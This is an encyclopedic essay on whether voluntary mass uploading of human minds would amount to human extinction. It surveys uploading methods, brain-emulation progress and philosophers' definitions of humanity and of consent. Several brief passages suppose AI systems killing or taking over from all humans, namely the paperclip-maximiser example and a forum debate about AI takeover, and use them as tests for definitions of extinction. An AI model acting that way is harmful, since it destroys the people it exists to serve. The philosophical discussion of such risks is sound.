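# Voluntary mass uploading: would it be human extinction if everyone consented?

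## What is voluntary mass uploading?

Uploading is a hypothetical procedure that makes a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, with the aim of continuing that person's mind. The resulting mind is called an upload. Nobody has uploaded a human being or yet knows how to, but philosophers, economists and a few neuroscientists have discussed the idea for decades. *Mass* uploading is uploading on such a scale that no biological humans (living members of the species *Homo sapiens*) remain. It is voluntary if everyone who uploads chooses to do so.

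In voluntary mass uploading, every step is someone's own decision, whereas asteroids and pandemics kill people who would rather live. At the end, the human species is gone, but billions of minds with human memories may continue. People disagree about whether this counts as extinction.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" in a strict sense that goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs by whatever means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An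 emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory, or report that there was none. A chatbot that talks like a dead relative is therefore not an upload, however convincing it is.

### Three ways to upload a person

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the usual list of uploading methods and describes three of them in some detail in *Mind Uploading* (2014). They differ in what happens to the original brain, which is also what matters for extinction.

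In destructive uploading, scanning destroys the brain. Chalmers imagines a technician who freezes the brain, works through it layer by layer, records the neurons and their connections, and loads this information into a computer model. Many people expect this method to come first, and current laboratory practice gives them some reason to. To map a brain down to its synapses (the junctions between neurons), researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image them one after another, which Zanichelli and colleagues call "inherently destructive". After a destructive upload, no biological person remains, only the upload. If the operators delay running it, the upload exists only as a stored file until they do.

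Non-destructive uploading would need a scanner that could read the same fine detail from a living brain without harming it. Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon, and today's non-invasive scans, such as functional MRI, still cannot pick out single neurons. If it did work, the original brain would be untouched, and both the biological person and the upload would be candidates for being the person who was scanned. In his example of a man named Dave, Chalmers calls them BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave naturally takes himself to be Dave, with Dave's friends and possessions, and takes DigiDave to be a copy. Non-destructive uploading therefore cannot end the species by itself, because everyone who went through it would still be a biological human.

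Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece. In the most discussed version, a tiny device attaches to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and connections, takes its place, and then moves to the next neuron. The process might take hours or years, and the patient might notice nothing. At the end the biological brain is gone, but there may well be a living body whose eyes and muscles are linked by radio to a computer that does the thinking. It is unclear whether this is still a biological human, because biologists did not devise the concept of a species with such a body in mind. No single replacement seems to be the point at which the person stops belonging to *Homo sapiens*.

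Whether Dave survives any of these procedures or dies and leaves a digital successor is a separate dispute, and Chalmers has no settled view on it.

### The scenario

Voluntary mass uploading is a hypothetical scenario in which destructive uploading becomes safe, in the sense that uploads reliably keep the memories and characters of the people who were uploaded. Over several generations, adults choose to upload. Some are ill or old, some want to join family who have already uploaded, and some are curious or think they will be better off. Nobody physically forces them, though they may face economic pressure. Biological births decline and eventually stop. The last biological human either uploads or dies of old age, and the uploads continue to exist.

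Whether biological humans die out depends on births as well as uploads. If everybody uploads at seventy, after raising enough children to replace themselves, everyone eventually uploads but the species continues, because there is always a younger generation that has not yet uploaded. Biological humans disappear if people upload instead of having children, or have too few to replace themselves.

The scenario requires strong assumptions. Suppose that half of each generation uploads childless and the other half has just enough children to replace itself. The biological population then halves every generation, and from eight billion it takes 33 generations, or most of a thousand years, to fall below one person. For that to happen in five generations, each must be roughly a hundredth the size of the one before. About 99 in 100 people in each generation would have to upload childless, and the rest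 could not have large families. That is possible, particularly if births were collapsing anyway. But it would be unusual for 99 in 100 people to freely make the same choice for over a century, and a sceptic may reasonably suspect that something besides free choice is at work.

### Where the idea came from

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote one of the best-known early accounts of uploading in *Mind Children* (1988). Its chapter "Transmigration" describes a future in which people can replace themselves with digital emulations of their own minds. The economist Robin Hanson then asked what a society full of such minds would be like, first in a 1994 essay, "If Uploads Come First", and later in the book *The Age of Em* (2016). There he imagines an economy in which uploads, which he calls "ems", are modified and selected for their productivity and do most of the work.

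Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask whether humanity would be extinct if every biological human were gone but emulations of humans were still running. Their subject is how AI research could help prevent human extinction, so they need some idea of what a human is, and they cite Moravec and Hanson to explain why this could become unclear. They leave the question open because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to most present work on preventing extinction, though they allow that it could become important later.

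Critch and Krueger set aside a second issue that is equally relevant to the scenario. They point out that humanity could become extinct without the Earth ever becoming unlivable if the extinction were "somehow willful", meaning that people could prevent it at every point but would fail to. They think this may be very important, but it is not their concern, and they advise attentive readers to take "human extinction" in places as shorthand for "involuntary human extinction". Voluntary mass uploading falls under both exclusions. It would be willful because even the last thousand biological humans could stop uploading and start having children, but would not. The exclusions are sensible in a research agenda about AI, but they leave open whether voluntary mass uploading would be human extinction.

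### How far brain emulation has got

As of late 2026, the technology is nowhere near human scale. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and of the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 in its brain. For mammals they have only fragments. The largest human sample that Zanichelli and colleagues list is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 neurons out of some 16,000 cells. Recording activity is harder than mapping wiring, which can be done in dead tissue. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once, and physical limits may make this impossible in mammals, so much of a human upload's behaviour would have to be inferred from brain structure. The team's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), says that emulations of animals with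 fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. A human brain has about 86 billion. Max Schons, who led the project, expects a human brain running on a computer "likely in the next few decades", as he wrote in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. These forecasts come from people who hope to attract talent and money to the field, so they warrant some caution.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined existing models of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. When virtual sugar touches a leg or virtual dust settles on an antenna, the program activates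 the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a handful of neurons that carry commands from brain to body, turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", and lets the body move, which changes what the fly senses next. Eon acknowledges that its neurons are highly simplified, that it set some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

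The objection neuroscientists pressed hardest was that the simulated body can already walk, and the brain model only sends it something like "go forward". Preserving Hope points out in its essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the whole connectome and produce much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington tested a version of this idea, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. They connected a simulated worm connectome to the fly's body and trained the combination by deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might manage the same. The comparison is imperfect, since The Transmitter reports that Eon also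 used reinforcement learning, while Eon's post describes controllers trained to imitate real flies. Still, it shows that lifelike walking is very weak evidence of a working brain.

Eon's own people conceded some of this. Philip Shiu, its head of engineering, who co-wrote the 2025 report, agreed that the system was not a "full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon privately, wrote that the company had not followed his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without very good evidence. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted the comment.

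The most telling criticism for human uploading came from the Carboncopies Foundation, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026). The foundation works towards brain emulation, so it has no interest in disparaging the field. One of its tests is whether the "upload" carries the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual animal. If it does not, it is a generic model of a fly. Mass uploading would need this individual information, which the demonstration lacked, because a generic human emulation, however lifelike, would not continue any particular person.

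### Three questions inside the word "extinction"

Suppose the technology works and mass uploading is complete. Someone who says humanity went extinct could mean any of three things, and some of them can be true while others are false.

In one sense, extinction means that a kind has ended. If "humanity" means a biological species, it has ended, because no members are left. If it means something wider, such as the beings who carry on human memories, languages and ways of thinking, it may have survived the change of material. Critch and Krueger left this question open. The answer depends on what "humanity" refers to and what it takes for a kind to continue, not on how the people involved feel.

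Whether people die in a mass upload depends on whether people survive destructive uploading. If they do, the species could disappear with almost no deaths except those of the few who never uploaded. If they don't, billions of people would die, each death followed by the creation of someone very like the person who died. The uploads would remember choosing the procedure, but they would be wrong to think they had been through it.

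The remaining claim is that someone has been wronged, meaning treated in a way they had a moral claim against. This claim is independent of the other two. If every couple on Earth decided against children and the last generation died peacefully, humankind would have ended and everyone would have died, but it would be hard to name anyone who had been wronged. If kidnappers uploaded one person by force while eight billion biological humans remained, the species would survive and, on the hopeful view of uploading, so would the victim, but the kidnappers would clearly have wronged her.

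Consent cannot keep a species in existence or stop a lethal procedure from killing the people who agree to it. It can affect whether anyone has a complaint, but that depends on what people thought they were agreeing to. A woman who expects to wake up after the scan, when in fact only her successor will, has not consented to what happens to her.

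## Would humanity be extinct if only uploads remained?

Leaving aside the awkward case of gradual uploading, *Homo sapiens* would have no living members after a mass upload. Whether humanity would also be extinct depends on the meaning of "humanity", which writers on extinction define in several ways.

### Narrow and wide definitions of humanity

On the species definition, humanity ends when the last biological human dies or uploads. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres calls the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* "terminal extinction" and reserves "final extinction" for the case in which we also leave no successors. Terminal extinction would happen without final extinction if genetically modified "posthumans" outlived the last ordinary humans, or if people built intelligent machines and then gradually died out. Uploads would be successors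 too, so mass uploading would be terminal extinction but not final extinction.

Even terminal extinction would not be certain, because it requires that *Homo sapiens* be gone forever. The species would have no members once the last biological human uploaded, but the uploads would have the human genome on file, perhaps some frozen embryos, and a very long time in which to use them. If they grew a human child after a thousand years, the species would have a living member again, and terminal extinction would not have occurred.

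Other writers define humanity more broadly. Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" uses the word to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life". Uploads fit this definition, but so does a machine that kills everyone to make paperclips from our atoms, a stock example from the literature on AI risk that Torres discusses. On Bostrom's definition, humanity would survive in both cases because the uploads and the machine are intelligent and come from Earth, and it makes no difference that the uploads remember being us.

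Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) is more demanding. He uses "humanity" for human beings because they are the only creatures we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he would extend the word to others if we ever "give rise to new kinds of moral agents". An emulation of someone who could follow a moral argument and act on it should be able to do the same, so humanity in Ord's sense would probably survive in the uploads, but probably not in the paperclip machine.

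In "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human both *Homo sapiens* and any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Uploads would count as descendants, since each derives from a particular human being, but their moral status is an open question. Many philosophers think that a being with no experiences has no interests that could matter. If they are right and uploads are not conscious, humanity would be extinct on this definition even if billions of uploads were holding conversations and going to work. Torres calls this normative extinction, in which we have successors but they lack something that successors ought to have. Torres illustrates it with a world exactly like ours, including the same poets and the same people in bars, except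 that nobody feels anything.

Torres thinks the wide definitions mislead the public. Torres attacks a cluster of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority), and argues that when their members warn of human extinction, they are not worried about the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as such. Torres attributes to this large and varied group some views that only a few of its members have published. But the definitions above do support the central point, because two people could both sincerely oppose human extinction while one campaigned against mass uploading and the other volunteered for it.

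### Finneron-Burns's case for human bodies

In *‘Humanity’* (2024), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives the fullest argument that uploads would not be humanity. She begins with the dictionary sense of "humanity", all living human beings taken together, and then describes cases in which human beings live on but humanity seems to be over.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves so few people, perhaps one man and one woman, that they can never rebuild the population, though they can feed themselves and reproduce. The species still exists. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, would think a few decent lives are better than none. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would think "what's the point?", and that nobody who works on preventing extinction would take much comfort from the survivors.

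In the Stupid Virus case, an infection removes people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens*, but they no longer have complex language, art or science. She connects this case with a group described by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who care less about the sum of happiness than about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. In their view the virus is as bad as extinction, because it ends what they wanted to continue.

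In Hell on Earth, everyone lives a wretched life because of, say, a climate disaster or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would say that humanity had not survived here either. She notes that flourishing might be part of what humanity *is*, so that humanity ends when people stop flourishing, or part of what makes humanity *valuable*, so that humanity continues but has lost what made it worth preserving.

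Her final definition takes the first of these readings, which is the weaker one. If the totalitarian government falls after two centuries and people begin to live well again, a definition that makes flourishing part of what humanity is implies that humanity went extinct and came back, even though billions of people were alive throughout and the liberators were descended from the oppressed. It is much more natural to say that humanity had two terrible centuries. The same is true of the virus if someone who is immune finds a cure. These cases are good evidence that we want more than the survival of human bodies, but weaker evidence about what the word "humanity" means.

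If Finneron-Burns is right that a collection of living human bodies is not enough for humanity to exist, the obvious alternative is to identify humanity with what humans can do, such as reason, make art and science, cooperate and flourish. She recognizes that humanity could then continue with no humans in it. She imagines that we all upload our minds to machines, and she grants that the machines could be cultured and emotional, and could go on making discoveries. They might fare better than we do, with no disease, no physical pain and less need to work. (A faithful emulation would include the brain's pain circuits, so someone would have to leave them without input or edit them out to prevent pain.) Anyone who objects to extinction because it prevents good lives would have to explain what is wrong with this outcome.

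She answers that many people would say that what matters is intelligence in *human bodies*, and flourishing that *humans* enjoy. She thinks this is reasonable but needs a defence, whether we put bodies into the definition of humanity or argue for their value separately. She takes her defence from Bernard Williams, who distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots write the symphonies may make no difference from the first point of view, but it can still matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that humanity is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and that it ends if uploads replace us, even if they can do everything we can.

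Last Man Standing, the Stupid Virus and Hell on Earth all include humans, so they can show that human bodies are not *sufficient* for humanity, but not whether they are *necessary*. If anything, they support the capacities definition, under which the uploads would count as humanity. The claim that humanity ends with uploading therefore depends entirely on the appeal to Williams.

She also draws a stronger conclusion, that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This does not follow from the definition. Somebody could agree that uploads are not humanity and still much prefer a world with uploads to an empty one, just as a childless couple may prefer leaving their house to a friend to leaving it derelict. (What, if anything, would be lost in a world of uploads is a question of value, and it stays open however we define the word.)

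Her definition also makes it hard to say when humanity would end in a voluntary mass upload. If each generation of biological humans is a hundredth the size of the one before, eight billion people become about 80 in four generations. On the species definition, humanity still exists at that point. On Finneron-Burns's definition, whether it does depends on how the 80 are doing. She says humanity is over in Last Man Standing because so few survivors are unlikely to flourish or to keep science and culture going. But the last 80 biological humans in this scenario have not lived through a catastrophe, and they have billions of uploads around them, many apparently their own relatives, who can run the hospitals and keep the libraries open. They could live very well, but they could hardly sustain physics or opera by themselves, and she does not say whether a culture produced mostly by uploads would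 count as theirs. She concedes in a footnote that it is vague how many humans make up humanity.

### Partiality to our own kind

The usual reply to the appeal to Williams misses its point. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological idea of a species "tracks what we have reason to value", and Greaves (2023) takes a similar line in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She wants to define existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event about as bad for the long-term future as early extinction would be, and she rejects "the extinction of the human species" as a definition. Extinction must come eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so only *premature* extinction could be a catastrophe. She argues that even this need not be a catastrophe if another creature takes our place and has what made humans special, which she identifies as intelligence and a high degree of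 sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad). She concludes that the best definition in terms of extinction is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", though she then looks for a broader one that also covers catastrophes in which nobody goes extinct. Sentient uploads would prevent extinction in this sense.

Greaves says she is judging from the impartial point of view, and Finneron-Burns has already conceded that from that point of view it makes no difference who has the capacities. A mother who saves her own child from a fire before a stranger's does not believe that her child is worth more from an impartial point of view, so pointing out that the children are equally valuable would not undermine her reason. If partiality to humans is like that, arguments from impartial value cannot refute it. Bostrom's remark is broader, since it concerns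 whatever we have reason to value, but it assumes without argument that kinship is not such a reason.

The better objections take partiality for granted and concern whom it favours. Kinship does not obviously stop at the edge of the species. Suppose a woman's father uploaded last year, and the upload phones her on Sundays, remembers teaching her to swim and worries about her job. She will probably feel closer to him than to almost any of the eight billion biological humans she has never met, whether he is her father or only a successor who believes he is. Finneron-Burns puts uploads and conscious artificial intelligences in the same category, as machines that could do what humans do. An appeal to kinship ought to separate them, because an upload may have a large family among us, while an AI designed from scratch has none.

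Finneron-Burns's claim that it matters *to us* that humans are the ones with these capacities also raises the question of who "we" are. The claim is easy to believe of the victims of a forced mass upload. In a voluntary one, nearly everybody has been willing to give up a human body, which is some evidence that they cared less about having one than her argument supposes. The evidence is not conclusive, because people can each have a good reason to upload without wanting everyone to do so. Somebody might upload to be with her husband and still wish that there would always be human children. But after the last upload, the only people left who could think that humans matter specially would be uploads, and they may well think that they are humans.

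Even if we accept this partiality, it does not define humanity. The mother in the fire favours her family, but that does not settle who belongs to it. If she has an adopted son, we learn that he is family from how they live together, and her partiality then extends to him. Similarly, partiality to humanity is a reason to care about whatever humanity turns out to be, and excluding uploads requires another argument. Finneron-Burns might reply that her definition is meant to reflect what people value, so their feelings are the right evidence. The definition then depends on the claim that most people, after thinking about it, would feel no kinship with an upload, and her only evidence for this is her own sense of what many would say.

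### When a species evolves into another

In what biologists call pseudoextinction, one species gradually changes into another until its living descendants are so different that taxonomists give them a new name. The old species has no members left, but every generation left offspring, and no individual could have been identified as the last. Torres says that in terminal extinction we would disappear like the dinosaurs and the dodo, but only the dodo left no descendants. Birds are descended from dinosaurs, and most palaeontologists now classify them as dinosaurs.

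If *Homo sapiens* evolved into a new species over the next million years, few people would mourn. Greaves says that this would not be a cause for concern in itself. In a footnote, Finneron-Burns considers our evolving into another species of the genus *Homo*, probably with greater abilities than ours. She presumes that most people who study existential risk would not think humanity had gone extinct, and comments that people do not seem to care about preserving the species itself. This is in tension with her own conclusion a few pages later, where it matters that the beings with reason and culture belong to our species. She could resolve the tension by saying that our kind includes our biological descendants, whatever taxonomists call them. The definition would then depend on living bodies and ancestry rather than on membership in *Homo sapiens*.

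Mass uploading resembles pseudoextinction in that both leave a species with no members but with successors who derive from it. However, the successors inherit almost opposite things. Evolving lineages pass on genes, but each individual's memories are lost when she dies. After a million years, our descendants would have hands and hearts much like ours but would know nothing of our languages or the names of our cities. Uploads would have no genes, since a file of DNA does nothing in an upload, but they would start with all the memories, friendships and quarrels of the people they came from.

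Someone who accepts evolved descendants as humanity but rejects uploads must therefore think that biological descent matters more than psychological and cultural continuity. That position is coherent, and a biologist might well hold it about species, because a species is a population of organisms that reproduce. Uploading produces no offspring, and no biologist would call the uploads a daughter species of *Homo sapiens*. So mass uploading is not literally pseudoextinction, and for the species it is closer to the dodo's extinction.

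That position is harder to hold about *humanity*, given examples like one that Finneron-Burns borrows from the philosopher Johann Frick. He imagines humans continuing in separate generations, each starting from scratch without knowing that the previous one existed. Frick says that the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Biological descent continues in his example, but the connection with past people and their work is gone. Uploads would keep that connection, at least at first. They might later change themselves so much that the resemblance faded, which would raise the question of whether humanity had ended at some point after the mass upload. The same question arises with evolution, and the answer is no clearer there.

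### Does it matter how it happened?

None of these definitions mentions consent, so whether humanity is extinct under them doesn't depend on whether people agreed to be uploaded. Suppose that in 2300 there are ten billion uploads and no biological humans. In one history, an army rounded everyone up and scanned them. In another, a company falsely told everyone that uploading was a reversible medical treatment. In a third, people knew what was involved and chose it. The uploads' memories of being scanned differ a little across the three histories, but the uploads match in every respect that the definitions mention, such as intelligence, consciousness, moral agency and descent from biological humans.

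On the species definition, humanity is extinct in all three histories. On Bostrom's definition, it has survived in all three. Finneron-Burns would call all three the end of humanity, because there are no human bodies in any of them. Ord's and Greaves and MacAskill's definitions do refer to the past, because Ord's new moral agents must be ones that *we* give rise to, and Greaves and MacAskill require *descendants*. But descent does not depend on the ancestor's consent. A child whose parents never wanted one is still their child, and an upload made by force still derives from the original person. The answer is therefore the same in all three histories on these definitions too, and universal consent does not affect whether humanity is extinct.

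Words that include a cause work differently. "Omnicide" means the killing, usually the murder, of everyone. If destructive uploading kills people, the army committed omnicide, the company arguably committed it by fraud, and in the chosen history the word would be strange. If people survive uploading, even the army did not commit omnicide, though it did something monstrous. The philosopher David Benatar separates killing-extinction from dying-extinction, roughly according to whether humanity's end is involuntary. Voluntary mass uploading fits his labels poorly, because on the hopeful view of uploading nobody has killed anyone and only the holdouts, who refused to upload, have died. Similarly, Critch and Krueger need the adjective in "involuntary human extinction" because the noun alone does not indicate whether anybody agreed.

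This matches how we talk about smaller groups. A village is empty whether its inhabitants fled, moved to the city for work or died of plague. Words such as "eviction" describe some of the ways a village can become empty, but they aren't part of what "empty" means.

The most promising way to give consent a larger role is to treat humanity as more like an organisation than a species. Finneron-Burns notes that people already talk about humanity as if it were a corporate entity that stays the same while its members come and go. Organisations can change themselves by agreement. If the members of a chess club vote to play bridge from now on, the club has arguably survived as a bridge club. If burglars seize the clubhouse and play bridge in it, the chess club has not become a bridge club. Perhaps humanity could likewise choose to become a digital people, while nobody else could make that change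 on its behalf.

This idea is attractive, but it fits the scenario badly. In voluntary mass uploading, people upload one after another for their own reasons, without a vote. Eight billion private decisions are not a decision by humanity, just as villagers who each move to the city have not decided to abolish the village. The idea also has an ugly consequence for the forced history. The uploads there have the memories and relationships of the people whom the army scanned, but on this view they are not humanity *because* they, or the people they came from, were victims. We do not usually treat victims that way. When an empire deports a people and bans its language, the survivors are still that people, even though they never agreed to the change.

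A dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, shows how hard it is to define "extinction" without considering its cause. In March 2025 the Forum held a debate week on whether it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. The organiser, Toby Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, defined "our" as belonging to Earth-originating intelligent life, because he thought most of the future's expected value probably lies in worlds where digital minds matter morally and are flourishing. He later added that it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems had at some point killed all the humans and were living good lives. He accepted this odd result for the purposes of the week, calling it "a feature not a bug".

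That case applies the fixed-population test to the worst history one could choose, and not everyone would accept the result. In the comments on Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, William Kiely objected that the definition completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning, because an AI could take over and wipe out biological humans without any "extinction" so long as the AI itself carried on. He ignored the definition when he voted. His objection is useful evidence of what the word suggests to an ordinary reader, but his example combines a change in who is left with a catastrophe and the loss of every human. Anyone who feels that this must be extinction may be reacting partly to the killing, and would need to ask whether they would feel the same if nobody were killed and the successors were people's own uploads.

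Tremlett replied that he might amend the definition so that a world of morally valuable digital minds would not count as extinction, while a takeover by an intelligent AI with no consciousness or moral value would. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, disliked building moral judgements into the definition, because people who do not believe in moral facts might disagree forever about whether an extinction had taken place. He also asked whether a small amount of moral value in one component of an AI system would be enough for the outcome not to count as extinction. The same difficulty affects Greaves and MacAskill's definition, since "at least comparable" moral status is a matter of degree and of moral opinion. Deciding whether humanity was extinct in their sense would therefore require settling some philosophical questions, as well as confirming that *Homo sapiens* had vanished.

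Cotton-Barratt proposed rebuilding the debate around four aims that MacAskill had listed. Securing any future at all for Earth-originating intelligent life and making human-controlled futures more likely would be on one side, and improving human-controlled futures and improving AI-controlled ones would be on the other. In the post containing that list, MacAskill also distinguishes total extinction, in which no Earth-originating intelligent life remains, from human extinction, in which no member of the human lineage remains. He includes descendant species, posthumans and human uploads in the human lineage, but not AI systems that take over. On his definitions, a world of conscious AIs that had killed everyone would be human extinction but not total extinction, which is much closer to what Kiely thought "extinction" meant. A world of uploads would be neither, even if the army had scanned everyone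 by force.

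## If everyone consents, is anyone wronged?

Consent does not affect whether humanity is extinct, but it often settles whether one person has wronged another. In the most favourable version of voluntary mass uploading, uploading preserves the person, so the woman who lies down in the scanner is the same woman who phones her daughter afterwards, and nobody has pressured or deceived her. Both assumptions are open to serious doubt, but making them lets us examine the effect of consent on its own.

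### Consent as a waiver

People have claims on each other, including the claim that nobody cuts into their bodies without permission. A surgeon who removes a tumour without asking the patient wrongs her, even if the operation goes perfectly. If she agrees beforehand, she gives up her claim and he does not wrong her. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, defines valid consent as consent that "successfully waives a right". The person giving it must be informed, free and competent, though according to Dougherty's *Consent* (2021), philosophers still debate exactly what this requires.

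Destructive uploading needs consent more than most procedures do, because the technician destroys someone's brain. Doing this to an unwilling person would be a terrible assault, even if she woke up afterwards as an upload in excellent health. If the person validly consents, the technician does not wrong her by scanning her.

However, a waiver removes only the claims of the person who gives it. Suppose a widow lets a builder demolish her cottage. He does not wrong her. But if the end wall holds up the neighbour's roof, he wrongs the neighbour, whose claim the widow cannot waive. And if it is the last medieval cottage in the county, demolishing it may be wrong even if it wrongs nobody. So universal consent could show at most that mass uploading doesn't wrong the people who consented, with respect to what they consented to.

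There may also be things nobody can validly consent to. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, notes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let someone kill you, and that a possible moral basis for this is that people cannot give up the rights at issue. This limit would matter a great deal if uploading turned out to be fatal, but it doesn't apply if uploading preserves the person, because then nobody who uploads is agreeing to die.

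### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, and compares this to the difference between dying and being dead. You might fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or you might mind both. Similarly, someone might object to how humanity ends, to the fact that it has ended, or to both.

Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them against their will. On the equivalence view, which Torres holds with some qualifications, there is nothing else to object to. Suppose a pandemic kills more and more people until nobody is left. Each death makes things worse, but the last one is bad for the same reasons as the others, with no extra loss because humanity has ended. And if everyone freely decided against having children and lived comfortably into old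 age, the end of humanity would not be bad at all. (Defenders of further-loss views think it could be very bad, even though nobody had suffered.)

Not every equivalence theorist would accept an extinction just because it was painless. Torres considers a case in which everyone dies instantly, without warning or pain. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies might see little wrong with this, but most people think that death deprives the victims of the lives they would have had. Extinction through voluntary childlessness avoids this problem because nobody dies early, and mass uploading avoids it because, as we assume here, the uploaders don't die.

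The equivalence view does count grief, and Torres thinks extinction might cause an unusual amount of it. People could not console each other, as they do in other bad times, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. David Benatar thinks that coming into existence always harms a person and that it would be better if humanity died out, but he still worries about the last generation. He suggests that their lives might be so miserable that people could be justified in having some children to slow the decline, which he calls "phased extinction". The last biological humans in the uploading scenario would have less to fear, since uploads could look after them and keep institutions running. They might still be lonely, and an equivalence theorist would count that against the process.

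### Finneron-Burns's contractualist argument

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose later definition of humanity excludes uploads, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma.

She assesses these reasons using contractualism, the theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other*. Roughly, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The objection must concern what the principle would do to some individual, not the sum of many people's small losses or the idea that the universe would be poorer.

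People who would never be born give no grounds for objection, because someone who never exists has no life that a principle could make worse and no point of view from which to reject it. The loss of civilization gives none either, because it is not, in itself, a loss to anyone in particular. A musician might be heartbroken that nobody will play Bach again, but her objection would then be to her own heartbreak, which counts as psychological trauma. The only remaining grounds are the pain or death of existing people and their trauma. Finneron-Burns concludes that if a principle permitting extinction had no *involuntary* bad effects on existing people, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong.

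Voluntary mass uploading seems to wrong no one, since nobody dies and people who suffer some pain or homesickness after uploading chose to take that risk. But trauma is harder to dismiss, because a person's own choice may not cause it. Suppose Anna gladly uploads at seventy and is then devastated to learn that no more human babies will be born. She chose to upload, but she did not choose that everyone else would upload or stop having children, so this effect on her is involuntary.

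Whether Anna could reasonably reject a principle that permits uploading depends on what the alternatives would do to other people. If she could stop everyone from uploading, a man with six months to live would lose decades or centuries of life. Since the species depends on births, protecting her from grief might also require some women to have children they don't want. Either burden seems heavier than hers. Even if millions of people shared her grief, her objection would be no stronger, because contractualists compare complaints one person at a time. A utilitarian would add up the grief and might reach a different answer.

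The comparison is closer if the other person is a healthy thirty-year-old who is merely curious about being an upload, since he loses less by waiting. Anna might also propose something far less demanding than a ban, such as a rule that people store eggs or sperm before they upload. This would burden the thirty-year-old very little and keep human births possible. He seems to have no reasonable grounds for rejecting it, so even on Finneron-Burns's approach, some ways of conducting a voluntary mass upload could be wrong.

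### Extinction by not having children

Almost nobody in the literature on extinction discusses universal uploading, but several philosophers have discussed a world in which everyone chooses not to have children. Jan Narveson defended a version of utilitarianism that counts only effects on people who exist or will exist. On his view, we should make people happy but have no duty to make additional happy people, so we have no obligation to keep the species going if everyone would rather not reproduce. David Benatar goes further and thinks dying out this way would be good. He accepts a dying-extinction, in which people stop having children, but not a killing-extinction.

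Parfit rejected Narveson's claim that the rights and interests of the affected people should determine population policy in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976). He returned to the issue in an unfinished paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), which opens with a case even closer to uploading. We discover how to live for a thousand years, but doing so would leave us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they have died.

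Optimists who think that most lives are worth living could still find nothing wrong with this if they accepted what Parfit calls the Narrow Deontic Principle, that an act cannot be wrong if it would not be worse for anyone. He thinks this principle is deeply mistaken. One of his examples is Clare, who knows that a child she conceives now will have a disease that kills it at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because its life will probably be well worth living and it would not otherwise have existed. So it seems that Clare can act wrongly without making anyone worse off.

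If Parfit is right, mass uploading could be wrong even if it wrongs nobody. But Clare is choosing which child to have, so her example does not show that anyone ought to have a child rather than none. Parfit treats cases in which different numbers of people would exist as the hardest, and says that some people find it plausible that adding happy people is not in itself better.

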